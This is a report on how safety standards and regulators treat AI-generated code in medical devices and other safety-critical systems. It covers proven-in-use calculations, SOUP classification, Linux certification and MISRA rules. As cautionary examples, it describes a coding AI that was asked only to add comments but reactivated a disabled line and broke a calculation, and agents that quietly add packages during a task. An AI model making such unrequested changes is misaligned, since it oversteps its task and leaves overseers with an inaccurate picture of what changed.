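Engineers can calculate how much operating history a proven-in-use claim needs. Suppose a device fails at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then *e*^(−*λT*). To show with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *λ*, the company needs a record so long that a device failing at rate *λ* would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of producing it:

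*e*^(−*λT*) = 1 − *C*

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

*T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *λ*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 3.0 × 10⁷ hours without a failure. This is about 3,400 device-years, or 1,000 devices running continuously for almost three and a half years. If one failure occurs during that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

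IEC's 2016 specification does not allow a proven-in-use claim for SIL 3, where the limit is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Demonstrating the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour takes a tenth as many operating hours as demonstrating the SIL 3 limit, or about 340 device-years.

ISO 26262 uses the same arithmetic at only 70% confidence, for which −ln(0.3) is about 1.2. It allows at most 10⁻⁸ incidents per hour for ASIL B and 10⁻⁹ for ASIL D, so carmakers need 1.2 × 10⁸ and 1.2 × 10⁹ hours without an incident, respectively. A million cars driven for an hour a day would reach the first figure in four months and the second in a little over three years, but few makers of industrial controllers or infusion pumps have that many units in use.

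The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the code stays the same, since an upgrade can add faults.

The conditions of use must also stay the same. The fault in the infusion pump's operating system, described earlier, appears only after 49.7 days without a restart. If every pump in the record restarted daily, 3,400 device-years of use would never have exposed it. The record would then be no evidence that a hospital could safely run its pumps for two months at a time.

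Finally, users must report failures reliably. If they report only one failure in ten, a device that fails at rate *λ* produces reports at *λ*/10, so the company needs ten times as many hours without a report, or 34,000 device-years in the example. Software failures are easy to miss in such records because a user may restart the device and carry on.

Newly written AI-generated code cannot use this route because *T* is zero, which makes the confidence 1 − *e*^(−*λT*) zero for any failure rate the company claims. Years of successful use of other programs the same model wrote do not help, because those programs contain different code. Tool qualification addresses whether that track record is evidence about the model as a development tool.

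Code from a human programmer also starts with no operating history, and the formula does not depend on who wrote it. But a coding agent makes it easier to rewrite code repeatedly. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 devices running around the clock. Together they accumulate 240,000 hours a day, so an unchanged program would reach 3.0 × 10⁷ hours in about 125 days. If an agent rewrites the program every 30 days, each version accumulates only 7.2 × 10⁶ hours. That supports a claim of about 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, about four times the target, and the next version starts with zero hours.

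A small change does not necessarily invalidate all of a program's operating history. CASS accepts evidence from an unbroken series of releases if the company can justify it quantitatively, which is easier when a release alters three lines than when an agent has restructured the program. A manufacturer could also freeze the agent's code while it builds up a history, but this would delay improvements and security fixes, which a connected device may need urgently.

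Some engineers doubt that anyone can hold software to such figures. Ladkin argues that engineers can derive a numerical reliability requirement for an operating system but cannot yet dependably assess whether the software meets it. Assessors can report what the developers did and why people think those methods help, Ladkin says, but most of the historical evidence that they help is missing. This lack of evidence also weakens the case for process evidence, although a documented process at least gives an assessor something specific to examine.

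### Linux has the use but not the records

Unlike new AI-generated code, Linux has run on huge numbers of machines for decades, but its developers did not write it for safety functions. Shape of Code identifies two main obstacles to certifying Linux: it has no evident requirements documents, and its developers do not claim to follow a rigorous process.

Long use alone does not solve this. The contributor who summarised Route 3S also wrote that engineers do not consider proven-in-use arguments feasible for software as complex as an operating system. Nobody has a full count of Linux installations, their hours of use or their failures. The installations run on different hardware with different settings, and the kernel, the core of the system, gets a major release every nine or ten weeks.

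An industry project called SIL2LinuxMP therefore tried Route 3S. Mc Guire's slides show that the team planned to fill the gap in requirements with part of POSIX, a published standard for how operating systems behave. For evidence, they would use an existing set of POSIX tests and data from a collection of test machines. The mailing-list contributor wrote that the project had failed and wanted to know why. ELISA (2024), announcing a seminar on the project's lessons and later work, still called using Linux in safety-related systems challenging.

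ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) is a Linux Foundation project that develops shared tools and processes for companies seeking certification. *ELISA Project Overview* (Ahmann, 2026) lists three things the project cannot do: make a company's system safe, take over the company's legal responsibilities, or create a separate Linux kernel for safety-critical use. Ahmann links the last limit to the argument from continuous process improvement, because a separate kernel would lose the benefit of the main project's constant review and correction.

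In May 2025 Red Hat announced that exida, a certification firm, had certified its Linux-based operating system for vehicles to ASIL B, the level that might apply to brake lights. Red Hat treated the Linux manual pages, which describe what each function should do, as the specification. Its engineers extracted requirements from them and wrote tests, according to the blog Shape of Code, though they seemed not to have linked the requirements to the code and tests yet. By the blog's rough estimate, a full set of tests would need 24,000 files, one for correct use and one for incorrect use of each of 2,000 functions and 10,000 options.

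The certificate covers the system as a "safety element out of context", meaning that Red Hat developed it without knowing which vehicle functions it would serve. A carmaker must still check that its vehicle meets Red Hat's stated assumptions. One reader of the blog, who was developing part of a product to IEC 61508, called the certification "a joke" and asked how Red Hat could have met strict coding and testing rules in such a large program. The blogger replied that the lower levels were a first step and that competition would raise standards.

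Codethink, a British software company, is aiming for a higher level, SIL 3. Moore (2025) reported in *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* that exida had accepted Codethink's argument about its development process. Exida checked the planned tests but not their results, and a final assessment was still to come. Under Codethink's process, automated tests run on every change, and the code is reviewed by the original project's maintainers, the maintainers of a shared software kit, and Codethink. A separate monitor watches the running system.

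Exida does not require modified versions to be reassessed if Codethink follows its approved process for changes, which exida will audit from time to time. This is especially relevant to code that agents rewrite often, because frequent rewriting rules out a claim based on operating history but not necessarily one based on a controlled process that repeats the checks on every version.

Red Hat's approach also suggests that a company could deal with an agent's undocumented code by establishing what the code should do and then testing it. The company might even have an advantage over Red Hat if it had approved requirements before the agent began. But Linux comes with evidence that new code lacks. Its changes have named authors, public discussions and a maintainer's approval, and its users report faults. In October 2026 ELISA adopted stress-ng, which tests systems under heavy load, and cregit,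 which traces individual pieces of code to the changes that introduced them. Cregit is useful only if the version history contains useful information about those changes.

### What each set of rules accepts instead of development records

| Rules | What can replace missing records | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304, medical devices | Requirements for the component, a review of its known faults, and tests in the device | Several duties do not apply to Class A software |
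| IEC 61508, Route 2S | Documented hours of use and fault history | SIL 1 and SIL 2 only, under matching conditions |
| IEC 61508, Route 3S | A new specification and design description, with review and testing of all the code | May take nearly as much work as new development |
| DO-178C, reverse engineering | Life-cycle data rebuilt from the code | Rebuilt requirements may repeat the code's mistakes |
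| DO-178C, service history | Controlled, relevant use with reliable problem reports | The regulator must agree which objectives it satisfies |
| ISO 26262, Clause 12 | A specification and tests of the unchanged component | Still needs evidence that developers followed a recognised standard |
| ISO 26262, Clause 14 | Field data from earlier vehicles | ASIL D needs 1.2 billion hours without an incident |
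| ISO/PAS 8926, Class II | Analysis of the software's design and complexity, with extra verification | Not recommended for very complex software from an unknown process |
| EN 50716, railways | Documented requirements and assumptions, and validation with the whole program | SIL 3 and SIL 4 also need failure analysis and protection |
| US nuclear dedication | Tests, supplier surveys, inspections and performance records | Must establish dependability as well as function |

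## Does AI-generated code fit the definition?

Most code that an agent writes for a medical device is not SOUP under IEC 62304. The agent writes it for that device, so it falls outside the first part of the definition. It meets the second part only if it counts as "previously developed" and lacks adequate records. Engineers still disagree about how to classify it, which matters because manufacturers have different duties for SOUP than for their own code.

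### Already developed and generally available

The infusion pump's dose routine does not meet the first part of the definition, which covers ready-made software. The agent wrote it for this pump when an engineer asked for it, and only the manufacturer has it. Anyone can use the same model, but another user's request would produce different code.

Code that a model reproduces from its training data is an exception. If the dose routine were a line-for-line copy of a function in a public library, the first part of the definition would fit, because the library's developers wrote that function for another purpose and published it. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (2025) mentions the risk that a model will repeat licensed snippets.

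OpenChain's *AI-Generated Code* (2026), from a project on open-source licensing, describes a US lawsuit over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In July 2024 the court dismissed a claim about missing copyright notices because it found that Copilot's output was not sufficiently identical to the original code. A safety engineer would instead want to know whether copied code contains a known fault. A copy with renamed variables might fail the court's legal test and still contain the fault.

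### Previously developed, without adequate records

IEC 62304 does not define "previously developed". If it means developed before the project began, the departed programmer's filter routine qualifies, but code that an agent writes during the project does not.

"Previously developed" could also mean developed before the manufacturer built the code into the device, but that would cover nearly all code, including code a human programmer wrote the day before. A team could then neglect its records, declare its own new code SOUP and be required to do less work. The 2015 note that stops manufacturers from calling a whole product SOUP suggests that the committee did not want this.

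A third reading starts from the training data. *Software Reuse in the Generative AI Era* (2025) treats AI-generated code as a new form of software reuse, which suggests that something previously developed ends up in the product. However, the definition applies to identifiable parts of the program, not to the patterns behind them. Human programmers also reuse patterns from code they have read, and nobody calls their work SOUP for that reason.

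The standard does not say which records are "adequate", but they can reasonably be judged against the documents it requires for the software's class. For Class C, these include plans, requirements, an architecture, a detailed design and test results, but no account of how the programmer thought of the code. By that measure, a missing detailed design makes the records inadequate, but a lost prompt does not. An agent can write a design document afterwards, but it would describe the finished code rather than record how it was developed.

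Poor control over AI use can also weaken the records. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* warns that an auditor might be unable to tell which code was written by people and which by an AI, or which AI and prompt produced it. Such a team may still have sound requirements and tests. Whether the records are adequate depends on the process the team followed when using the agent, so one of two identical routines could count as software of unknown provenance while the other does not.

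Some of the disagreement comes from a looser use of the acronym. Wikipedia's *Software of unknown pedigree* applies it to software with an unknown development process or unknown safety properties. Much AI-generated code fits that description, but only the IEC definition determines which clauses apply.

### Four ways to classify the code

The standards do not answer the question directly. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, another mailing-list message, Ladkin wrote that he knew of no provision in the aviation standards for code from a language model. The second edition of IEC 62304 may not help either. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), the July 2026 working draft puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements and concerns products that contain AI.

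Engineers therefore argue by comparison. They can treat the code as SOUP, the manufacturer's own code, the output of a tool, or work from an outside supplier.

The best argument for classifying AI-generated code as SOUP is that the manufacturer lacks the understanding that normally comes with writing a program. Pradeep (2026), in *When the Code Your AI Wrote Fails a Patient*, imagines an AI-written diagnostic module that passes validation but, 18 months after it ships, misclassifies results for an unusual combination of patient data. Nobody on the team can fully explain the failure because nobody fully wrote the module, and the developer who accepted it, nominally its author, may only partly understand it. Pradeep does not call such code SOUP, but wants manufacturers to treat it as a distinct category in their design controls, the procedures that govern how they develop a device.

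This argument describes a real weakness, but the manufacturer can respond by reading, questioning, simplifying or discarding the code.

StarFish Medical, a device design firm, considers AI-generated code the manufacturer's own in *What Is “Vibe Coding” and Should I Use It*. It wants such code "treated no differently than any other piece of software", with the usual requirements, reviews, version control and tests. It also says that developers should discard generated code they do not understand, even if it works, which excludes the code to which the argument for SOUP applies best.

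Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) gives a more general defence. It argues that code an AI wrote with little human editing can meet the FDA's expectations, though it reports that many regulatory consultants think otherwise. In its view, no code is compliant in itself, including code written by a human engineer. Compliance comes from the evidence around the code, which a manufacturer can supply whoever or whatever wrote the lines.

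Innolitics supports this with precedents. The FDA has cleared devices built using agile development, in which teams plan and build in short cycles, although people once expected it to reject this approach. IEC 62304 never prescribed a schedule. The FDA has also cleared command-line programs and software libraries that have no graphical interface. These cases show that the FDA can accept new methods if there is evidence to support them. They are weaker support on authorship, because they concern the form of a product or the timing of its development, not whether anyone on the team understood the code.

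Suppliers of engineering tools hold similar views. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* argues that a model can write the code but not the safety case, the reasoned argument that a product is safe enough. IAR's *AI writes the code. Who guarantees the quality?* argues that evidence, not coding speed, is the constraint in regulated work.

People who compare AI to a tool often start with compilers, which turn source code into processor instructions that hardly anyone reads. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes developers at a conference who expected people to stop reading AI-generated code too. They recalled that some programmers resisted C because it gave them less control than assembly language. Trail of Bits finds the analogy reasonable at first glance but disputes it.

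One difference between a compiler and a coding agent is that a language standard defines what a C program means, so engineers can check whether the compiler preserved that meaning. A request to "add a low-battery warning" does not specify the voltage that triggers it, how long the voltage must stay low, or which other alarms take priority. The agent makes these design decisions, and the manufacturer must account for them as it would for a programmer's.

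A second difference is what the manufacturer must keep. Christian Kaestner, one of 73 experts on the drafting project, says in Jama Software's webinar record *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that manufacturers must control whatever they need to recreate their software. The source code and the right version of the compiler and its settings may be enough for compiled software, but a saved prompt and a model name are not enough to recreate an agent's output, so the manufacturer has to keep that output as source code.

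The Johner Institute treats a language model as a tool under the quality management standard ISO 13485. It thinks manufacturers need not validate the tool if they review and test its code as thoroughly as human-written code, except where the tool writes critical algorithms. BioT's *Vibe Coding in Medical Devices* also classifies coding assistants as tools and requires the same review for their output as for any other code. It would bar them from writing safety algorithms and medical calculations, so they could not write the dose routine or the alarm code in the hypothetical pump.

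Lastly, AI-generated code can be compared with code written by a contractor. A company that pays an outside firm to write its alarm code stays responsible for the result. IEC's *Health software* (2019), a draft second edition that never took effect, defined the manufacturer as the party responsible for the design even if a third party does the work. Code that a contractor writes for the pump is not ready-made software, and the buyer can require development records in the contract. The comparison encourages useful habits, such as specifying the work in advance and inspecting it on delivery.

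The comparison with a contractor works less well once something goes wrong. A contractor has staff who can explain a decision and a quality system that the buyer can audit, but an agent has neither. The manufacturer can assess the company that provides the model, as BioT recommends, but that company only sells access to the model and takes no part in designing the pump. Innolitics instead compares the agent to a junior engineer who takes instructions from a manager, which would make the code the manufacturer's own.

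Companies also need to decide who answers for the code internally. Pradeep cites research by Aikido Security on whom organisations blamed when AI-related software failed. Of those surveyed, 53% blamed the security team, 45% the developer and 42% whoever merged the code. A manufacturer could avoid this confusion by naming a responsible engineer for each component before release.

Some of these four views are compatible. Classifying the agent as a tool or a supplier determines how the manufacturer should assess the agent, but not which duties apply to the code. By the wording of IEC 62304, new code for the device is the manufacturer's own, and the manufacturer may have further duties regarding the agent that wrote it.

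Most of these commentators have a commercial interest in the answer. Innolitics guides companies through FDA clearance, StarFish designs devices for clients, and the Johner Institute offers help with validating language models. BioT, IAR and Jama Software sell products to engineering teams, and Pradeep's company, BotGauge AI, sells the kind of automated testing his article recommends. The commentators may still be right, but they base their arguments on the rules and professional experience, and don't compare how safe devices turned out to be under each classification.

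### Would the SOUP label reduce the work?

An obvious objection to calling the agent's code SOUP is that the manufacturer would have fewer duties. Stirbu and colleagues note that the developer's design and implementation duties do not apply to SOUP. The table compares the main duties for Class C code, whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone.

| Activity | Manufacturer's own code | SOUP |
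|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements for the software system (5.2) | Also functional and performance requirements for the component (5.3.3) |
| Architecture | Structure of the software and its interfaces (5.3.1 and 5.3.2) | Also the hardware and software the component needs (5.3.4) |
| Detailed design | A verified design for every unit and interface (5.4.2 to 5.4.4) | None |
| Unit verification | Acceptance criteria and checks for every unit (5.5.2 to 5.5.5) | None |
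| Integration testing | Tests of the combined parts (5.6) | The same |
| System testing | Tests against the software requirements (5.7) | The same |
| Risk analysis | Defects in the software's functions (7.1.2) | Failure or unexpected results (7.1.2) |
| Known faults | The manufacturer's own problem reports (9) | Also the supplier's anomaly list, if there is one (7.1.3) |
| Identification | Version control of every item (8.1.1) | Title, maker and unique designator (8.1.2) |

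The objection is correct for Class C. A unit is the smallest part the manufacturer divides its software into. If the dose software has eight units, labeling it SOUP removes the need for eight detailed designs and eight sets of unit checks. In return, the manufacturer must write requirements for the component and record what it needs to run, which is much less work when the component is small and its source code is available.

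The checks on the code's internal workings would disappear. For Class C units, clause 5.5.4 calls for acceptance criteria for things such as event order, fault handling, memory use and behaviour at the limits of the permitted inputs. If the dose routine divides by the drug's concentration, a unit test can give it a zero directly. In a system test, the pump's screen may reject a zero, so the fault stays hidden until a hospital server sends one by another path.

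Detailed design, one of the lost duties, may be worth less than it seems. The Johner Institute asks what a unit's detailed design could contain, since a design divides something into parts and a unit is by definition what the manufacturer does not divide further. Even if that criticism is right, it does not apply to unit verification.

The label would save the most work in Class C, which covers the software that can do the most harm. It makes less difference in the lower classes because Class B requires unit verification but no detailed design, and Class A requires neither.

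The broad reading of "previously developed" would also reward poor record-keeping. A manufacturer could delete an agent's transcripts, skip the design documents, and then cite the missing records as its reason for not verifying the units. The clause on legacy software already offers a similar, less demanding route to compliance, and Kaestner says it "has to some extent been used to cheat". The drafting team has proposed moving that clause to an annex that contains only guidance.

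Supporters of the label have a good reply to this. The manufacturer could perform every duty it owes for its own code and also assume that the code's origins are unknown. The "SOUP" label would then serve as a warning to reviewers without excusing anyone from those duties. Reviewers would look for functions that nobody requested, for example, which Bishop and colleagues worried about in commercial products. They would also not treat a tidy explanation in the comments as evidence that someone had thought the design through.

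### SOUP duties with nothing to apply to

When the SOUP label is used as an addition, it contributes less than one would expect from the list of SOUP clauses. Those clauses are written for software from a supplier who releases numbered versions, publishes faults and serves other customers, and the pump's alarm code has no such supplier.

Under clause 8.1.2, the pump company would record itself as the maker and a number from its own version-control system as the designator. It must record that number for its own code anyway. The model's name would also be useful, but it does not identify the code, because the same model may have written hundreds of other routines in the pump.

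AI-generated code has no anomaly list to review under clause 7.1.3. The model's provider may publish the model's known weaknesses, but it cannot report that a particular alarm stays silent after a nurse mutes it twice. The manufacturer will learn of such a fault only from its own tests or staff, or from a hospital.

The duty in clause 6.1 to evaluate upgrades and patches also has nothing to apply to, because a new version of the model does not repair code that an older version wrote. The manufacturer must find and correct any fault itself, then repeat the affected tests.

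Three SOUP duties can still apply to AI-generated code: specifying what the component must do, establishing what it needs to run, and considering how it could behave unexpectedly. Good engineers do all three for their own code, so most of any special treatment for AI-generated code would have to come from outside the SOUP clauses.

Pradeep proposes that manufacturers set rules for when developers may use AI, require extra review and testing of the code it writes, and mark that code in the configuration management system. A separate category for AI-generated code is easiest to maintain while such code is a minority. Pradeep puts its share at 40% or more of new code in enterprise development. If an agent writes the whole program, marking its code no longer distinguishes one part from another, and the 2015 note would prevent the manufacturer from calling the whole program SOUP.

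A manufacturer that labels only part of a program as software of unknown provenance must specify which code the label covers. *Software Reuse in the Generative AI Era* points out that an agent may produce one large program without the usual division into subsystems. The manufacturer would then have to divide the program before classifying any part separately.

### Packages that an agent adds

Third-party packages that the agent installs clearly fit the definition. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to let the pump's web server export its event log as a compressed file. Instead of writing a compression routine, the agent installs an open-source package, which requires two more. All three packages already existed, anyone can download them, and nobody wrote them for this device, so they are SOUP in the ordinary sense even though an agent chose them.

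All the SOUP duties can be applied to a package that an AI introduces, because the package has a name, a maker and a version. It may also have a public list of faults and many other users. BioT says that manufacturers should treat any such package as SOUP and monitor it for security flaws. Innolitics does the same when it takes over a prototype, identifying the third-party packages, listing them in a software bill of materials, and replacing any that are insecure or out of date.

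In practice, libraries added by an AI agent can be hard to notice. A programmer at a medical device company would normally have to justify a new library, whereas an agent with permission to install software can add one midway through a long task. The engineer may see a working export button and overlook three new lines in a configuration file. A manufacturer can guard against this by comparing the list of packages before and after each change, and by blocking the change until someone has approved every addition.

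*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement. It identifies the unpredictable addition of outside packages as one of the risks of AI-generated software, and would restrict both people and agents to modules that human reviewers had certified. A medical device company would then do the SOUP assessment before the agent started work. Someone would still have to check that each module suits the device, because certification for general use does not show that a module is fast or accurate enough for a pump.

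An agent can also copy a function from a public project into the manufacturer's code. The function is also SOUP, like an installed package, because the definition covers any identifiable part of a program. But it will not appear in the list of packages, and the manufacturer will not receive notice when the original developers fix a fault in it. If the agent only takes an idea from the project and writes its own version, the result is new code.

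### Existing modules that an agent rewrites

Suppose the manufacturer has a well-documented module that controls the pump's motor, and an AI agent rewrites it to run faster. The new version is the manufacturer's own code, and the requirements for the motor still apply. But the detailed design and unit test results describe the old code, so the manufacturer must update the design and repeat the tests. IntuitionLabs says more generally that calling a change "maintenance" does not justify less verification.

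A module's records can go out of date even when nobody meant to change its behaviour. StarFish describes a developer who asked an AI only to write comments, which don't affect how a program runs. The AI also reactivated a disabled line of code. That line created a second variable with the same name as an existing one, and a calculation began to return zero. Anyone who relied on the description of the task would have seen no reason to retest the module. StarFish therefore calls for a person to review the exact lines that changed and forbids AI changes that the developer does not know about.

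A module without records is harder to classify. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* says that SOUP can be a snippet of source code from another project in the same organisation. This is right if the snippet's records are inadequate. If an agent rewrites the departed programmer's filter routine, the company has new code that it commissioned for the pump, and it can document the work properly this time.

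The rewrite can carry over mistakes from the original code. If the original filter ignored pressure changes shorter than two seconds and the pump needs to detect changes lasting one second, an agent that works from the old code will probably keep the two-second delay. Tests that compare the new filter with the old one will then pass. The manufacturer has good reason to stop treating the filter as SOUP only if it has used the pump's own requirements to establish what the filter should do.

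Many changes are small. If an agent alters three lines of a 2,000-line SOUP module, the other 1,997 lines have no better records than before. The module is still SOUP, and the original's history of use is now weaker evidence for the modified version.

### A prototype from before the quality system

NSF, a testing and certification organisation, says prototype-driven development is common in medical device software. In a hypothetical example from Innolitics, cardiologists use a language model to write a program that detects early signs of heart failure from a wearable heart monitor. The program works on their test data, but it has no error handling or documentation and depends on unverified libraries. The cardiologists later decide to turn it into a product.

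Such a prototype fits the second part of the definition better than any other code an agent writes, because it existed before the regulated project began and there are no adequate records of its development. It would still fit even if the cardiologists had always hoped to build a device.

But the manufacturer cannot call the prototype SOUP if it makes up the whole product, and an unsold program does not count as legacy software. The manufacturer could treat the algorithm as a SOUP component inside a larger program, or adopt it as its own code and complete the missing work.

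Innolitics applies the term SOUP only to the third-party packages. It keeps the cardiologists' algorithm, writes requirements, analyses the risks, surrounds the algorithm with checking software and tests the result. Yet it begins by treating the algorithm as a "black box", as engineers often have to treat SOUP, and its worked example does not mention a detailed design of the algorithm. If a missed warning could lead to a patient's death and nothing outside the software reduced that risk enough, the program would be in Class C. The manufacturer would then have to produce a detailed design of the algorithm if it counted as the manufacturer's own code, but not if it counted as SOUP, so that classification would determine whether Innolitics's steps were sufficient.

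The other option is to rewrite the prototype from scratch, which Innolitics warns could delay a product by a year or more. A coding agent may shorten the programming considerably, since it can write a new version from approved requirements inside the quality system, with design and test records from the first day. The manufacturer would still have to show that the new version detects heart failure as well as the old one. It could run both versions on the same heart recordings and have cardiologists examine every case where the results differ.

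## What have regulators said about AI-generated code?

Most of what regulators have published about AI in safety-critical products concerns models that run inside the product. They have said much less about conventional code that a model wrote during development. One of the clearest positions on such code comes from MISRA, a British consortium that writes coding rules for critical systems but has no regulatory powers.

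### AI in the device and AI as the author

The infusion pump could use AI in two ways. In the first, a trained model runs inside the pump and chooses the dose from the patient's weight, heart rate and breathing. In the second, a coding agent writes an ordinary formula in C, engineers compile it, and the agent plays no further part. These designs raise different safety problems, though trade articles may describe both as AI in medical devices.

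A generative model inside a device may give different outputs for the same inputs, whereas the compiled formula gives the same dose each time. If an outside company hosts the first pump's model, an update may suddenly change the pump's behaviour. The second pump's code stays the same until the manufacturer releases a new version, even if the coding model changes in the meantime.

The two designs also need different tests. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, quotes the FDA as saying that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI devices. The dose formula has both, so the older methods still apply to it. The concern with the formula is whether anyone specified, reviewed and understood it.

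A product can both include a generative model and run code that a model wrote. The FDA cleared UpDoc, a device with a language model, in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. UpDoc would count as a generative AI device because of that interface, whether a person or a model wrote the protocol's code.

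### The FDA's draft guidance and discussion paper

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on device software functions that use one or more AI models. The FDA marked the draft "not for implementation at this time" and took comments until 7 April 2025. Even final FDA guidance generally makes recommendations rather than creating legally enforceable duties.

The draft's advice shows that the agency had trained models in mind. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that developers should train and validate algorithms on data that reflect the patients who will use them, and that models may drift, or become less accurate over time. A fixed dose formula has no training data of its own and does not drift, although it can become unsuitable if hospitals start using a stronger concentration of the drug. Tarver said the agency was still considering comments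 before issuing a final version.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper has less force than draft guidance. The FDA said the paper did not propose policy changes or communicate even its proposed expectations for future submissions. The law firm Covington warned in its summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), that formal policy could take months or years.

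The paper covers devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality", according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA had explained the phrase in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background document for an advisory meeting, which said that the AI must play a critical role in the device's primary functions or "directly enable its output". The document also described products that may give variable outputs for the same inputs and rely on models that change often. These descriptions fit a model operating in the device, so the second pump almost certainly falls outside the definition, even though its dose function would not exist without the coding agent.

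The FDA proposes to grade a function on how independently it acts and on how much harm a wrong output could do. It would then test the finished device on up to ten elements, such as whether it recognises an emergency. According to Innolitics, one element covers dosing by weight, unit conversions and implausible values. An engineer could use such cases to test an AI-written dose formula, but the FDA proposes them for a model that does the calculation itself.

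The FDA's questions about agentic AI in the paper concern agents that are themselves devices or parts of devices. A coding agent also fits the FDA's description of agentic AI, which covers systems that plan and carry out tasks over several steps or use outside tools, but an agent that only edits a manufacturer's source code does not diagnose or treat anyone. Covington notes the FDA's statement that some agentic systems may not be subject to device regulation.

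The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about a model's architecture, training data and updates, which device manufacturers could then cite. This information would describe the model in general, but not how an agent arrived at the pump's alarm code.

Covington, Katten and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, each summarise the paper's topics, and none mentions using AI to write conventional device code. This omission does not show whether the FDA approves of the practice or objects to it.

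RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the public submitted more than 500 comments. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asks for objective criteria for placing a device on each scale and for tests tied to specific clinical tasks. Those requests also concern AI in the device. Other commenters may have raised code generation, but comments are not binding and express only their authors' views.

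The binding US rules for the second pump are therefore the general ones. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality system regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to plan the design, define its inputs, review and verify the results, and control changes. These duties apply whether a person or an AI writes the code. The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software covers packages that an agent adds, and its guidance on computer software assurance is relevant to the agent as a tool.

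### British and European authorities

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has also focused on AI as a product. Its AI Airlock, which began in 2024, lets manufacturers work through regulatory problems with AI medical devices under supervision. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported that at an October 2026 conference in Boston, US and UK officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI products.

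NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which turn a consultation into clinical notes, likewise concerns AI that staff use in care. The agency's clinical safety standard, DCB0129, is more relevant to AI-generated code. It requires suppliers of health IT systems in England to keep a hazard log and produce a clinical safety case, whether their staff or an AI agent wrote the code.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which is binding law, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. This applies regardless of who or what wrote the code. In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, published non-binding answers on how the Regulation and the AI Act fit together. The answers cover "medical device artificial intelligence",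 meaning AI that is a device or part of one. Notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices for the EU market, can use them when a device contains an AI model, but must rely on the general requirements for conventional code written by AI.

### Aircraft, cars, railways and nuclear plants

Guidance in other industries also deals mainly with AI in products and operations rather than AI-written code. In aviation, this is the focus of EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning and the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, neither of which is binding. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI elements in road vehicles. In the same year, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly published principles for using AI systems in nuclear applications, without creating new requirements. None of these documents permits or bans using an agent to write flight, braking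 or reactor protection code.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marked "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, and the European railway standard EN 50128 had a similar entry. This technique uses AI to respond to faults while the equipment is running. The entry does not cover the use of AI to write code, though it could mislead a reader who searches the standards for "artificial intelligence".

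ISO and the IEC have addressed AI's role in development more directly in ISO/IEC TR 5469, their 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI systems. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from the use of AI "to design and develop safety related functions", which is broad enough to include a coding agent. However, technical reports set no requirements, so a company cannot claim compliance with this one in place of IEC 61508.

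### MISRA's position on AI-generated code

MISRA C restricts how programmers use the C language, because C leaves some operations undefined. For example, C does not define what happens when a signed whole number grows too large for its storage. The 2025 edition has 223 guidelines, according to *MISRA*, a slide presentation by the chair of the group that writes them (Banks, 2025). Of these, 22 are mandatory, 153 required, and 47 advisory, and one is disapplied by default. A project may also formally disapply other advisory guidelines.

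Projects that use conventional code generators have long had more leeway in following coding guidelines. MISRA (2025) defines automatic code generation as the translation of an executable model, usually a diagram of a control system, into equivalent source code. Engineers maintain the model and seldom edit the code, so rules that make code easier for people to read matter less. MISRA therefore publishes a plan that reclassifies some guidelines for such code.

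Rozenau (2025), who contributed to MISRA C:2025, writes in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* that the edition does not extend this leeway to language models. According to Rozenau, MISRA holds AI-generated code to the same standards as human-written code because a language model lacks the deterministic guarantees of a model-based generator. *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard*, a press release in DEVOPSdigest, gives the same account and adds that projects are advised not to use the reclassification for AI-generated code.

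To check a conventional code generator under ISO 26262, engineers may run unit tests on the diagram, then run both the diagram and the generated code on the same test cases and compare the results. MISRA calls this back-to-back testing. If the diagram closes a valve at 8 bar and the code closes it at 9, the comparison exposes the error. Engineers can't do this when an agent works from the sentence "close the valve when the pressure is too high", because there is no executable diagram to compare with the code. If they gave the agent a complete diagram and asked it to translate that into C, they could still use back-to-back testing.

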